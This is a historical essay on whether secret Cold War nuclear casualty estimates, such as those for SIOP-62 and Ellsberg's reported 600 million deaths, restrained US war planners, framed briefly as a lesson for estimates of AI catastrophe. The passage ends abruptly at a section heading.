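# Whether detailed nuclear casualty estimates restrained war planners, and what this suggests about estimates of AI catastrophe

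## What the estimates were and what restraint would mean

From the late 1940s through the Cold War, American government agencies estimated how many people a nuclear war would kill or injure, nearly always in secret. William Burr (2023), a historian at the private National Security Archive, traces the rise in estimated deaths from millions at first to tens of millions by the mid-1950s, when the hydrogen bomb entered the arsenal. Presidents and planners read these estimates, and the war plans behind them stayed in force.

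In June 1961, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, reported on the likely results of the Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP), the plan for general nuclear war that had replaced separate Air Force, Navy and Army plans. According to Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011), the Chiefs expected the first version, SIOP-62, to kill about 108 million of the Soviet Union's 217 million people, and 104 million more in China, if the United States launched its full force. The alert force alone, the part ready to go at short notice, would kill about 80 million in the Soviet Union. Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst working at the Pentagon, later disclosed a wider estimate from the same year of roughly 600 million deaths. Whether such estimates restrained anyone matters today because researchers and executives now estimate the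 chance of an AI catastrophe while continuing to build AI.

Fatalities are deaths; casualties are deaths plus injuries. Officials and historians often use the words interchangeably, which can double or halve a figure. In an attack on nuclear forces alone, injuries would about equal deaths, according to studies reviewed in *The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979), by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. Unredacted calls the 80 million "casualties" in a passage about deaths. It also gives the full-force toll as 54 percent of the Soviet population, but 108 million out of 217 million is 50 percent, the share Burr uses.

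### How an estimate was made

The Defense Atomic Support Agency's *The Effects of Clean Nuclear Weapons* (1962) sets out the whole procedure. The agency, which studied weapons effects for the Pentagon, compared ordinary bombs with "clean" ones that give off less radioactivity in a series of imagined attacks on the Soviet Union.

The analysts started with a list of targets. One version combined airfields, missile sites, submarine bases and command centers with arms factories, power plants and population centers. Another kept only the military targets. Where several targets lay close together, the analysts usually chose one aim point near the middle of them.

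They then assigned one weapon to each of 607 aim points for the smallest attack on the combined list. These weapons totaled 971 megatons (a megaton is the force of a million tons of TNT), enough for at least an even chance of moderate damage at most targets. For attacks of about 3,000 and 10,000 megatons, they increased the size of the weapons until severe damage became highly probable.

Real war planners also had to allow for bombers and missiles that would never arrive. They planned to meet a damage expectancy, a preset probability that a target would suffer a required level of destruction. The National Security Archive's *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs* (2014) reports that a secret 1959 government study, which led to the first SIOP, called for 90 percent, with the chance of delivering any one weapon between 75 and 90 percent. A bomber with a 75 percent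 chance of arriving can't meet that standard alone, even if its bomb is certain to destroy the target once it arrives. Two such bombers, if they fail independently, reach 1 − (0.25 × 0.25), or about 94 percent. SIOP-62 set 95 percent for targets that directly threatened the United States, so planners assigned two or more weapons to some aim points. Each extra weapon that arrived would add its own blast and fallout, even if an earlier one had already destroyed the target.

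Once the weapons were placed, the Defense Atomic Support Agency's computer program calculated the deaths from blast. It divided each Soviet city into rings, and the rings into tracts less than half a mile on a side, and treated everyone in a tract as standing at its center. It then measured the distance from each tract to the explosion and looked up the chance of death at that distance. Expected deaths are the sum Σ nᵢ p(dᵢ), where nᵢ is the number of people in tract i and p(dᵢ) is the probability of death at distance dᵢ. The program divided the countryside into some 7,500 larger cells.

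According to *Casualties Due to the Blast, Heat, and Radioactive Fallout* (Daugherty, Levi and Von Hippel, 1986), virtually all government calculations based the probability of death on Hiroshima. They took the death rate there at a given blast pressure and applied it wherever a larger bomb would produce the same pressure. This method made no separate allowance for the much larger fires that a larger bomb could start, and the official counts left out the effect of smoke on the climate.

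Estimating deaths from fallout required a further calculation. A weapon that explodes at ground level draws soil into the fireball, and much of it falls within a day as radioactive particles in a long swath downwind. The Defense Atomic Support Agency used average spring winds, computed the dose a person outdoors would receive, and reduced it according to the person's shelter. A simple wooden house with no basement let in half the radiation. The analysts assumed that survivors of the blast would reach shelter but that some would come out for several hours a day. Time outdoors matters a lot. Daugherty and colleagues calculated that a person who stays behind a perfect shield for two days and then goes out for two hours a day reduces the exposure only about twentyfold. Official estimates assumed that a dose of 450 rads, a unit of absorbed radiation, would kill half of those exposed within 60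 days. The same researchers placed that figure near the top of the plausible range, and a lower lethal dose would mean more deaths from the same fallout.

Finally, the estimated death toll depended on when the counting stopped. A 1958 government report estimated that an American counterattack would kill 71 million people in the Soviet bloc and China immediately, and a total of 196 million after 30 days. Starvation and disease might kill as many people again in the following months, but few official counts covered those months.

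The totals were uncertain, and the Office of Technology Assessment advised readers to trust comparisons between scenarios more than the absolute numbers. Government estimates of deaths from a Soviet attack on American military and economic targets, with nobody evacuated, ranged from 35 to 77 percent of the population, mainly because analysts disagreed about shelter, the readiness of Soviet forces and the height of the explosions. But the totals also depended on choices planners could make. In the Defense Atomic Support Agency's results, ordinary weapons burst on the ground across the combined target list killed seven or eight times as many people as air bursts over military targets alone. The agency concluded that an attacker pursuing almost any military strategy could inflict "almost any desired level of population destruction", from a few percent to near obliteration. Keeping deaths at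 the low end required, among other things, not attacking several dozen military headquarters in cities.

Planners began with a goal for damage to military and economic targets, and the death estimates were mostly a by-product calculated at the end. A staff could meet all its requirements without ever asking whether the number of deaths was too high.

### Who made the estimates, who read them and why

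From 1960 the Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff, at the Air Force's bomber headquarters in Nebraska, prepared the SIOP, and the Joint Chiefs used it to answer the White House's questions about what the plan would do. Each year until 1963, the Net Evaluation Subcommittee, a secret staff of the National Security Council, estimated the results of a nuclear war for the president. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs led the subcommittee, and the heads of the CIA, the Atomic Energy Commission and civil defense sat on it. The civilian analysts under Robert McNamara, secretary of defense from 1961, made their own estimates to decide what weapons to buy.

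These groups estimated American losses more carefully than Soviet ones. President Eisenhower's directive to the subcommittee was the National Security Council's *NSC 5816* (1958), in which he asked above all for the injury that a Soviet attack could do to the United States. For Soviet loss of life, he wanted a "general order of magnitude" and expected no detailed analysis. He also reserved the decision on who would receive each report. President Kennedy told those at his first briefing to keep it secret, and after a magazine article mentioned the meeting, substantially fewer people attended the next one. The National Security Archive's *Long-Classified U.S. Estimates of Nuclear War Casualties During the Cold War* (2022) attributes the long secrecy to the scale of the estimated deaths. Because voters could not see the figures, any influence the estimates had must have come through a small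 number of officials.

Those officials used the figures to judge war plans, set the size of forces, compare the two sides and prepare for arms control talks. One such comparison, the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Summary of Population Fatalities from Nuclear War in 1966* (1962), is a table sorted by who strikes first, what they target and how much warning there is. For a surprise Soviet attack on military and urban-industrial targets, it lists 75 million dead in the United States, 115 million in Western Europe and 65 million in the Soviet Union. Later estimates rose as Soviet forces grew. According to a 1967 interagency report cited by Burr, a Soviet first strike could have killed 48 million Americans in 1964 and could kill 91 million in 1968.

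### Deterrence

Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening a response the attacker would find unbearable. In *Recommended FY67 71 SRF* (1966), a memorandum to President Johnson, McNamara gave American nuclear forces two tasks. "Assured Destruction" was the ability to inflict unacceptable damage on an attacker even after it had struck first. "Damage Limitation" meant limiting American losses if deterrence failed.

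There is no technical answer to how much damage is unacceptable. RAND was a research institute that advised the Air Force. Its paper *Objectives of the United States Military Posture* says that a proposed standard of 10 million Russian dead might not always be enough to deter Soviet leaders, who might accept the loss if they feared something worse from waiting. Under McNamara, the Pentagon settled on a standard of destroying 20 to 25 percent of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, two of his former analysts called this a judgment by the secretary.

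Under the theory, the estimates are hard to read as warnings because a high death toll was partly the purpose of the plan. The 1959 study behind the SIOP listed Soviet casualties of more than 35 percent among the advantages of its preferred attack. Two years earlier, the Net Evaluation Subcommittee had described the unplanned effects of bombs on or near cities as a "bonus". An officer who saw the figure of 108 million in 1961 could take it as grounds for confidence that no Soviet leader would knowingly bring that about.

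That defense is incomplete. If killing a quarter of the population is enough to deter, deterrence does not explain a plan that would kill half of it, though the comparison is rough because McNamara's standard applied to the American forces that survived a Soviet attack. Deterrence can also fail, and somebody would then have to decide whether to carry out a plan that could no longer serve its main purpose.

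### Three kinds of restraint

In response to a casualty estimate, leaders might avoid nuclear war (restraint of use), planners might make the war plan less deadly (restraint of plans), and governments might build fewer weapons (restraint of forces). Different people make these decisions at different times, and an estimate that strongly influences one decision may hardly affect another.

A president in a crisis thinks first of deaths at home, and an estimate of tens of millions is a strong reason to step back. But the estimate is not an instruction to the targeting staff. To lower the toll, someone with authority has to remove targets from the list, raise the height of the explosions or accept a lower damage expectancy. Agreeing in principle is much easier. In *Memorandum from Gen. Lemnitzer to McNamara, June 15*, Lemnitzer (1961) reported that the Joint Chiefs favored "minimizing the likelihood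 of destruction not directly associated with the objectives of our attacks", in the same month that they supplied the figure of 108 million. A president may even have a reason to leave the plan alone, if he believes that its horror keeps the peace.

Casualty estimates were used to argue both for and against expanding forces. In 1957 the Net Evaluation Subcommittee estimated 46 million American deaths in the mildest of its four scenarios and as many as 85 million in the others, and its analysts recommended missile defenses, fallout shelters and bomber forces on constant alert. Five years later McNamara used a similar number to argue against buying the Air Force the means for a disarming first strike. He told Kennedy that about 100 Soviet missiles would survive such a strike and could kill roughly 50 million Americans, and Kennedy let his advice stand. Estimates of deaths can also hold down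 a weapons budget by showing that more weapons would find little left to destroy. McNamara compared the share of Soviet targets, including population, that his planned forces would destroy with the share that the largest forces requested by the services would destroy. *Memorandum from Maj. Smith to Gen. Taylor, October 21* relays his conclusion that the bigger forces ran into "strongly diminishing returns".

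Four questions help to tell influence from coincidence:

1. Who saw the number, and when?
2. What decision was open to them?
3. What changed afterwards in use, plans or forces?
4. Does something else explain the change?

Dismay at an estimate does not count as a change in plans. According to the minutes of the National Security Council (1956), Eisenhower told his advisers that they were "simply unequal to imagining the chaos and destruction" of a thermonuclear war. At the same meeting, the council then decided how many years' worth of copper and other materials to stockpile for such a war.

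An estimate can appear in the argument for a decision without having influenced it, since officials can fit the argument to a decision they have already made. In 1963 a critic of the Pentagon's case for 1,200 Minuteman missiles observed that its framework had changed from that of the previous two years. The note sent with this criticism, *Comment on DOD Memorandum*, predicts that McNamara's analyst Alain Enthoven would respond by changing the rationale "without changing the figures". Cost, better weapons and rivalry between the services can also influence a program, whether or not officials have casualty estimates.

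Restraint in using nuclear weapons is the hardest kind to trace to the estimates. The United States and the Soviet Union never fought a nuclear war, but a president could fear one without a precise death count, and he also had political and moral reasons to hold back. The best evidence that the estimates mattered would be a leader who cited the expected deaths when rejecting an attack, or who favored an attack before a briefing on them and opposed it afterwards.

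## Eisenhower's secret briefings and the first single war plan, 1954–1960

Eisenhower heard an estimate of the deaths from a nuclear war in nearly every year of his presidency, and he had the authority to change the plans behind it. His reactions are therefore a fair test of whether such estimates could influence war plans.

### Rising estimates, 1954 to 1957

In November 1954, a forerunner of the Net Evaluation Subcommittee considered only what a Soviet attack would do to the United States. Its analysts imagined an attack in mid-1957 by some 1,000 bombers whose crews had little chance of getting home. According to the National Security Archive, they expected a high-altitude attack to kill 9.6 million people in industrial areas, or 4.4 million if people left the cities in time.

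Later evaluations also looked about three years ahead, and from 1956 they examined the American counterattack in detail as well. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum for Admiral Radford* (1956) summarized that year's evaluation. The analysts had roughly quadrupled their figure for the Soviet stockpile, and they now assumed that Soviet forces could deliver 5,000 megatons on the United States, up from 700 a year earlier. In a surprise attack, American casualties exceeded 50 percent and the national government was "virtually wiped out". The whole exchange took 14 hours. The analysts concluded that by 1959 either side would be able to launch an attack that ended in mutual destruction.

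The officers who wrote the summary for Admiral Arthur Radford, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said the conclusions had again impressed on them the urgent need for better air defense. They also noted that the Strategic Air Command, the Air Force's long-range bomber force, would need more forces and facilities to get its aircraft off the ground within five to seven minutes of a warning. In the declassified text, they never suggest that the casualties were a reason to revisit the American war plan.

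The 1957 evaluation, which estimated 46 to 85 million American deaths, led to similar recommendations. In that year's imagined war, the American counterattack hit military targets, including 74 government control centers. Soviet civilians died from fallout, from strikes on targets in their cities, or from bombs that missed. After the briefing, Eisenhower met privately with the subcommittee's staff to discuss what future reports should assume. He decided that the counterattack in the next report should aim to paralyze the Russian nation immediately, with less emphasis on military targets.

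### What Congress heard

Congress heard estimates too, sometimes from officers promoting their own weapons. In June 1956 Lieutenant General James Gavin, who ran the Army's research and development, described to members of Congress a nuclear war with nearly half a billion casualties. The Soviet Union had only about 200 million inhabitants, so the total must have included many people in other countries. It may have counted only deaths, not injuries.

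The Army was using the estimate to support its request for nuclear weapons. *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (Norris, 2013) reports that Gavin put the Army's total requirement at 151,000 warheads, with 106,000 for the battlefield, 25,000 for air defense and 20,000 to support allies. Gavin thought a typical field army might use 423 warheads in one day of intense combat, not counting those fired at aircraft. The American stockpile for all the services peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967.

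The estimate presumably helped the Army because it made the Air Force's all-out bombing plan look excessive. But the Army's alternative was more nuclear weapons of other kinds. Norris counts rivalry between the services among the main causes of the arms race and considers all such requirements arbitrary, large or small. So a general could present an appalling death toll in good faith and still be arguing for a bigger arsenal.

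Three years later the estimate of American casualties became public, while the number of people American forces would kill remained secret. At congressional hearings in June 1959, civil defense officials described an attack on 70 key cities and 154 military bases. According to Time's *The Atom Facts of Attack*, they expected it to kill 23 million Americans outright and fatally injure another 25.9 million, while some 20 million more would survive burns, blast injuries or radiation. Gavin, by then retired, called the attack "entirely realistic". The total of about 49 million deaths was very close to the figure Eisenhower had heard in secret the previous November.

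### Fifty million dead and a favorable balance

The National Security Council's *1958 Report of the Net Evaluation Subcommittee* (1958) describes a hypothetical surprise Soviet attack at midnight in May 1961 and puts immediate American deaths at 12 million. Within a year, 50 million of the country's 179 million people are dead and nine million are sick or injured. Almost nobody in the federal government survives apart from the vice president and the secretary of the interior.

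In the scenario, the American counterattack killed 41 million of the Soviet Union's 206 million people at once, 106 million within 30 days and 114 million within six months. Across the whole Soviet bloc, including China, 196 million people were dead after 30 days and 215 million after six months. Fallout caused most of the increase.

Between the first month and the sixth, deaths in the bloc rose by 19 million, while total casualties fell from 249 million to 229 million. The total fell because the number of living injured dropped from 53 million to 14 million, as some died and others presumably recovered. An official who quoted only total casualties would have given the impression that the toll was falling.

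The analysts still concluded that "the balance of strength would be on the side of the United States", based on what each country would have left to fight with. More than 400 American medium and heavy bombers would remain usable, against 67 Soviet ones, and Soviet economic output would fall by about 75 percent for a year. They considered it highly probable that the United States would survive as a nation. The idea behind this thinking "is who dies a little bit less than the other guy", Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear weapons, told the Center for Public Integrity, an investigative news organization.

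The subcommittee judged that survivors on both sides would generally have enough food and housing, because so many others would be dead. But it expected problems with distribution and medical care, and famine for a time in the northeastern United States.

The favorable balance also depended on the American alert force getting at least 15 minutes' warning. Without it, the subcommittee thought, the balance could shift to the Soviet Union. The analysts had played the imagined war only once, and they admitted to guessing about Soviet tactics, missiles and the makeup of the stockpile. They still found the results realistic enough to support 13 conclusions, including the need for urgent work on missile defense, a fallout shelter program, and stocks of food and medicine around the country. They also noted that their main conclusions had recurred year after year, and took this as a sign that they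 were sound.

### "A human limit"

Eisenhower heard these results on November 20, 1958. According to minutes of the National Security Council (1958), his national security adviser, Gordon Gray, spoke first after the briefing. Gray proposed a study of whether mainly military targets or an "optimum mix" of military targets and urban industry would better deter the Soviet Union. He seems to have prepared the proposal beforehand, since the file includes a typed draft with handwritten changes. The idea of a study therefore did not begin with the president's shock at the briefing.

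The briefing did give Eisenhower his reason for agreeing. The imagined counterattack had targeted every Soviet city with more than 25,000 people. He recalled that the military had once thought it enough to destroy only several dozen targets in the Soviet Union. He wanted to get back to a list of targets whose destruction would "most economically" paralyze the country.

Neil McElroy, the secretary of defense, warned that dispersed and protected Soviet missiles could survive and keep firing even if American forces destroyed the cities. Eisenhower replied that the purpose of the attack was to destroy the Soviet will to fight, and that the devastation described in the briefing would do so within 30 hours. He said that it made no sense to also demand "100 per cent pulverization," and that there was "a human limit" to the devastation people could endure.

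In context, Eisenhower was talking about how much punishment the Soviet population could take before it stopped fighting. Destruction beyond that point was wasted. Readers often take the phrase as a moral protest, and some moral feeling may lie behind it, but he did not call the 106 million Soviet deaths too many. The National Security Archive interprets him as finding the level of destruction about right but not wanting it to increase. The long list of cities also resulted partly from his request for a counterattack that would paralyze the nation.

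The clearest moral objection came from the State Department. Gerard Smith, its head of policy planning, had heard the same briefing and wrote to Under Secretary Christian Herter a few days later. In *Oral Presentation of the Annual Report of the Net Evaluation Subcommittee*, Smith calculated that planners had assigned 100 megatons to Moscow, equal to 5,000 Hiroshima bombs, and assumed that about 66 would arrive. Four kinds of missiles would hit the city before the first bomber reached it. He pointed out that the counterattack also covered targets throughout China, apparently because the analysts had assumed that North Korea would attack South Korea.

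Smith set aside the morality of destroying the Soviet Union itself, but he had "serious doubts" about a retaliation whose fallout would gravely harm countries outside the war. He added that officials used to hear that a doctrine of restraint governed the bombing plans, and that it was "difficult to see any fruits" of it here. The council could have included his question about neutral countries in the study that Eisenhower had just approved, but it asked only about deterrence and the need for forces able to attack Soviet weapons.

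### The optimum mix

Lieutenant General Thomas Hickey, the subcommittee's new staff director, ran the study. It was so secret that even the subcommittee's regular members, such as the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, had no part in it. Hickey's staff compared attacks on military targets, on urban-industrial targets and on a mixture of the two. They asked which would deter best and which would let the United States "prevail" if deterrence failed. Under official policy, prevailing meant surviving as a nation while the enemies of the United States lost the will and ability to fight.

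In October 1959 the staff recommended the mixture. According to the National Security Archive, the staff expected it to destroy or neutralize most of the enemy's nuclear forces, slow its armies, break up its government and military control, and paralyze its war industries indefinitely. They listed the heavy Soviet casualties and casualties of 15 percent in China among its advantages.

Eisenhower had asked for an economical list of targets but received a case for combining two lists. The terms of the study made this outcome likely. An attack on two kinds of targets will nearly always achieve more than an attack on either alone, so the combined attack was bound to score well unless the staff counted deaths against it. Smith would have counted at least the deaths in neutral countries.

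Hickey's staff were less confident about the future. They wrote that once the Soviet Union had a long-range missile force, the assumption that the United States would prevail would become "questionable", and even survival might be doubtful. They proposed destroying the missiles before launch and getting as much warning as possible. This gave planners another reason to keep military targets on the list and to prepare for preemption, which means striking first in the belief that the enemy is about to attack. In February 1960 the Joint Chiefs approved the optimum mix, though they disagreed about other parts of the study.

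The annual evaluation for 1959 put American deaths at 60 million within a year, and Soviet deaths at 96 million, even with American forces on alert for two days beforehand. It attributed more than half the deaths on each side to radiation. Government experts disagreed about that share. Burr recounts that in the same year David Beckler, the executive director of Eisenhower's Science Advisory Committee, said fallout casualties would be enormous but only a small portion of the total. The disagreement had little effect on the choice of targets, because the planners used damage to the target as their standard.

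### How a 90 percent goal multiplied weapons

Hickey's staff chose a damage expectancy of 90 percent because they considered certainty impractical and too expensive, and thought a lower figure would raise doubts about whether the target was worth attacking. The Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff, led by General Thomas Power, who also commanded the Strategic Air Command, built SIOP-62 around goals at least that high.

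A simple calculation shows what such a goal does. Suppose that a weapon arrives with probability *a* and, if it arrives, destroys its target with probability *d*. If planners assign *n* weapons that succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one destroys the target is:

1 − (1 − *ad*)ⁿ

If *a* is 0.75 and *d* is 0.9, values chosen here only for illustration, a single weapon has a 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675 chance of success.

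| Weapons assigned | Chance of destroying the target | Gain from the last weapon | Average number of explosions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.675 | 0.675 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.894 | 0.22 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.966 | 0.07 | 2.25 |

Two weapons fall just short of the required 90 percent chance of success, so the planner has to assign a third. The third adds only seven percentage points, but it is as likely as the first to arrive and explode. The formula does not include deaths, so a target beside a city of a million people gets the same three weapons as one in an empty desert.

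The planners also needed more weapons because they demanded a higher chance of delivery than the American high command required. The high command had set a minimum of 75 percent, but Burr (2007), in *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill*, reports that SIOP-62 averaged 85 percent.

The results were sometimes absurd. The National Security Archive's *U.S. Nuclear War Plans A "Hazard to Ourselves as Well as Our Enemy"* (2004) gives the example of a Soviet city the size of Nagasaki, which the United States had devastated with a single bomb of about 22 kilotons (thousands of tons of TNT). SIOP-62 assigned three 80-kiloton weapons to a similar city, with about eleven times the explosive power if all three arrived. In a preemptive strike, the full force would have delivered more than 3,200 weapons to 1,060 targets, or about three per target.

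### The plan and its critics

SIOP-62 was a plan for launching everything available. Its 16 options differed mainly in how much time the United States had to prepare. The first was an immediate launch of the alert force, and the last allowed 28 hours to launch all forces. According to Burr, the planners chose 1,043 aim points, 706 of them in the Soviet Union. The targets included at least 130 cities in the Soviet Union, China and their allies.

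George Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's science adviser, thought the planners' cautious assumptions about delivery and damage had led them to plan far more destruction than necessary. Army and Navy leaders and the commanders in the Atlantic and the Pacific agreed. One complaint was that weapons that missed their targets would still "kill a lot of Russians and Chinese". Field commanders worried most about fallout on their own troops and on people in friendly countries near the targets. The planners' own calculations supported this worry, because they showed radiation above the limits the Joint Chiefs had set. The guidance did tell planners to limit ground bursts in Eastern Europe and to keep civil destruction there to the minimum that military necessity required.

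General David Shoup, the commandant of the Marine Corps, objected that the plan treated the Soviet Union and China as a single set of targets, whether or not China was in the war. According to the commentary site TomDispatch, he said that a plan to kill millions of Chinese when it wasn't even their war was not a good plan, and added, "This is not the American way." Like Gerard Smith two years earlier, he was concerned with who would die, while most of the other critics questioned how many weapons the job required.

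None of this persuaded Power, who decided to continue under the existing guidance. Admiral Roy Johnson, who became deputy director of the planning staff in 1961, later said that Strategic Air Command officers "never seemed to be satisfied that to kill once was enough". He thought they wanted overkill because it brought them prestige, more forces and a larger budget. The Navy's complaints about excess were partly self-interested, since it was also competing in that contest and had a growing fleet of missile submarines, but the Army and the president's science adviser had reached much the same conclusion.

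Eisenhower approved SIOP-62 late in 1960. He reportedly said that the plan "frighten[ed] the devil out of me". He may have accepted it because the services would otherwise probably have kept separate and overlapping plans, and he had only weeks left in office to demand a better plan. He also seems to have believed that a war with the Soviet Union would turn nuclear quickly, and that a country fighting to win "could not be meticulous" about how it used force.

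The historian David Alan Rosenberg's *The Origins of Overkill* (1983), a source for later accounts of SIOP-62, follows American nuclear planning from 1945 to 1960 and argues that the Strategic Air Command's planning grew beyond the control of presidents and their advisers. The command's own figures support this argument. Its *Atomic Weapons Requirements Study for 1959* (1956) listed 1,209 aim points in just one part of its request, more than two years before Eisenhower reminisced about a list of several dozen. In remarks published by the Naval History and Heritage Command, Rosenberg also stresses how far the West had come to rely on nuclear weapons against Soviet conventional forces as well as nuclear ones. That reliance left a president less freedom to cut the plan.

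Eisenhower's complaint about cities may have had some effect. In the 1958 evaluation, the alert force alone struck 253 population and industrial complexes, well above the minimum of 130 cities given for SIOP-62. But the two counts use different units, and many military targets were in or near towns. Expected deaths barely changed. In June 1961, the Joint Chiefs reported an estimate of 108 million Soviet deaths, compared with 106 million in the briefing that had prompted Eisenhower to speak of a human limit.

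## The Joint Chiefs' 1961 answer to Kennedy and what followed it

The Joint Chiefs sent the White House an estimate of deaths a few weeks before their June 1961 report on the likely results of SIOP-62. This estimate was much larger than the one in the report, and historians know of it only from Daniel Ellsberg, who drafted the question it answered and saw the reply.

### The question and the graph

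Ellsberg had just turned 30. He worked for RAND, which had in effect lent him to the Office of the Secretary of Defense for much of that year. He had studied how American commanders in the Pacific controlled their nuclear weapons, and in January he had briefed McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, on the war plans. He told Bundy, among other things, that the plans called for attacking cities as well as military sites, no matter how the war began.

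Ellsberg (2009) admits in *American Planning for a Hundred Holocausts* that he meant his question to embarrass the Joint Chiefs. Officers he knew on the Air Force planning staff were convinced that nobody had ever calculated how many people the plans would kill in total, so he drafted a simple question for the Chiefs: if they carried out their plans for general war, "how many people will be killed in the Soviet Union and China?" He expected them either to admit they had no answer or to improvise one so low that he could easily discredit it. Either response would have helped the secretary of defense in a dispute over changing the plans. Ellsberg left out other countries so that the Chiefs' staff could not ask for more time to calculate deaths in, say, Albania.

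Robert Komer, who worked under Bundy, sent the question in Kennedy's name. About a week later he showed Ellsberg the reply, a single sheet marked "For the President's Eyes Only". It was a graph of expected deaths over time, which rose in a straight line from 275 million within hours of the attack to 325 million after six months, where the graph ended.

That same morning Ellsberg drafted a second question, about deaths in every other country that American attacks would affect. The answer came about a week later, as a table with footnotes. The Chiefs expected roughly 100 million more deaths in Eastern Europe. Fallout might kill another 100 million in Western Europe, depending on the wind, and at least 100 million in countries bordering the Soviet bloc or China, such as Finland, Austria, Afghanistan, India and Japan. Fallout from bombs exploding on the ground at Leningrad's submarine pens would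 wipe out Finland.

These figures add up to about 625 million deaths, or 525 million if the wind kept fallout away from Western Europe. Ellsberg rounds the total to 600 million. The total covers only deaths from American weapons, since he had not asked about the injured and the Chiefs did not include Soviet retaliation. As many as 200 million of the dead would have been in allied or mostly neutral countries.

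### What Ellsberg concluded

The speed of the answers surprised Ellsberg almost as much as the numbers did. He concluded that the Chiefs had known what their plan would do and were not embarrassed to tell the president. He thought people who could report such a figure so calmly would also carry out the plan if ordered to, and he came to believe it was unrealistic to hope that the forces on alert would never be used.

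Daniel Ellsberg knew many of the planners, had drunk beer with the colonels who worked on the plans, and considered them capable, conscientious and patriotic. This frightened him, because it suggested that ordinary people in any nuclear state would do the same work. He also blamed the presidents. Eisenhower had approved the plan, and the Chiefs evidently did not expect Kennedy to dismiss them or dismantle the plan when he saw the casualty estimates.

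Ellsberg included himself among the people whose behavior he now wanted to understand. In 1961 he had been working to make sure that American forces could survive a Soviet attack and still threaten unacceptable damage. A review published by the Arms Control Association cites his statement that from that day his overriding purpose in life was to prevent any such plan from being carried out. The estimate shocked him more than anyone else on record, but according to UMass Amherst, which holds his papers, he first tried to give leaders more flexible war plans and lost faith in deterrence only in the late 1960s and 1970s.

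Ellsberg inferred his conclusions about the Chiefs from two pieces of paper. He was not present when they discussed the question, if they did, and his account does not describe Kennedy's reaction. Their prompt answer might mean that the figures already existed, or that a staff with a computer needed only a week to produce them. The graph's straight line over six months is also odd, because in the Net Evaluation Subcommittee's 1958 report most of the delayed deaths came within the first 30 days. Perhaps someone calculated only the two endpoints and drew a line between them, or Ellsberg remembered a simpler graph than the one he saw.

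The subcommittee had been estimating Soviet deaths in a general war for years, so his Air Force friends were wrong if they thought nobody had. Its reports were so closely held that officers on the planning staff could easily not have known about them.

### The missing document and the surviving report

Nobody has produced the graph or the table. Burr calls the documentary record "elusive", but he notes that many Pentagon records from the early 1960s remain unprocessed at the National Archives, so the papers may still be found. Unredacted describes Ellsberg as having compiled the estimate himself, which contradicts Ellsberg's own account.

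The best available check is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Berlin Contingency Planning* (1961), dated June 26. The Chiefs wrote it to answer questions from Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state who was advising Kennedy on the dispute with the Soviet Union over access to West Berlin. The document became public in 2011. Burr (2020), in *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War*, reports that the document later disappeared from the web, probably at the Defense Department's request.

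The document supports Ellsberg's description of the Chiefs' manner. They told the White House matter-of-factly what share of the Soviet and Chinese populations their forces would kill or injure, and added that the United States "clearly would prevail" if it struck first. They were vaguer about American losses, predicting "many millions of casualties". They said the Net Evaluation Subcommittee's latest results were not available to them for this purpose, although their chairman led the subcommittee.

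The Chiefs estimated that a full-force attack would inflict casualties on 54 percent of the Soviet population and 16 percent of the Chinese. For the alert force, the shares were 37 and 10 percent. The Chiefs did not define casualties or say how many of these people would die, so the familiar figure of 108 million Soviet deaths does not come directly from them.

Later writers converted the percentages into numbers of people and often called them deaths. With populations of 650 million in China and 217 million in the Soviet Union, the Chinese share comes to 104 million casualties and the Soviet share for the alert force to 80 million, as published. The Soviet share for the full force comes to 117 million, but the published number is 108 million. That is 54 percent of 200 million, so someone may have used a rounder population figure. This would explain why published versions put the share at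 either 54 or 50 percent, since 108 million is about 50 percent of 217 million. If the Chiefs' casualties included the injured, as the word normally implies, they expected fewer Soviet deaths than any of these figures suggest.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which published Burr's 2023 article, first gave Ellsberg's estimate as a total of 275 million deaths and later corrected this to roughly 600 million. According to Ellsberg, the smaller number covered only immediate deaths in the Soviet Union and China.

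The two estimates compare as follows:

| Region | Ellsberg's account (deaths) | Joint Chiefs, June 1961, full force (casualties) |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union and China | 275 million at once, 325 million within six months | About 221 million |
| Eastern Europe | About 100 million | 4 million |
| Western Europe | Up to 100 million | No figure for American fallout |
| Other neighboring countries | At least 100 million | No figure |

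Much of the gap arises because Ellsberg's total and the June report cover different countries. Up to 200 million of the deaths in Ellsberg's total were in places for which the June report gave no figure.

The cutoff date explains some of the remaining difference. The Chiefs' June report counted the effects of fallout for only the first 72 hours, with a 60 percent allowance for shielding, while Ellsberg's graph covered six months. The longer period could add many deaths, since Soviet deaths in the 1958 evaluation more than doubled in the first 30 days. But the cutoff cannot explain all of the difference, because Ellsberg's figure for immediate deaths in the Soviet Union and China, 275 million, already exceeds the 221 million casualties in the June report.

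The rest is conjecture. The June figures covered the forces assigned to the SIOP, and the Chiefs noted that these figures left out weapons that regional commanders had kept for their own plans. Ellsberg's question was about "plans for general war", so the answer may have included those weapons. By his account, more than a thousand fighter-bombers armed with hydrogen bombs were within range of the Soviet Union and China. The two estimates may also have assumed different amounts of shelter.

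The figures for Eastern Europe are the hardest to reconcile. The Chiefs expected only four million casualties there, 2.6 million of them in Poland, because the SIOP called for attacks only on military installations in these countries, mainly 166 airfields. They put this at about 4 percent of the population, so the six countries had about 100 million people in all, and Ellsberg's figure would mean that nearly all of them died. Months of fallout and the regional commanders' weapons could have raised the toll far above four million, but a toll as high as Ellsberg's is hard to believe without a document to support it. Ellsberg may have misremembered the number, or the Chiefs' staff may have supplied a crude upper limit.

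The total of 600 million depends on one man's memory, and part of it looks doubtful. His broader point is better supported. The surviving report shows that the Chiefs told the White House they expected more than 200 million casualties in two countries, even counting only three days of fallout.

### Why the planners wanted near certainty

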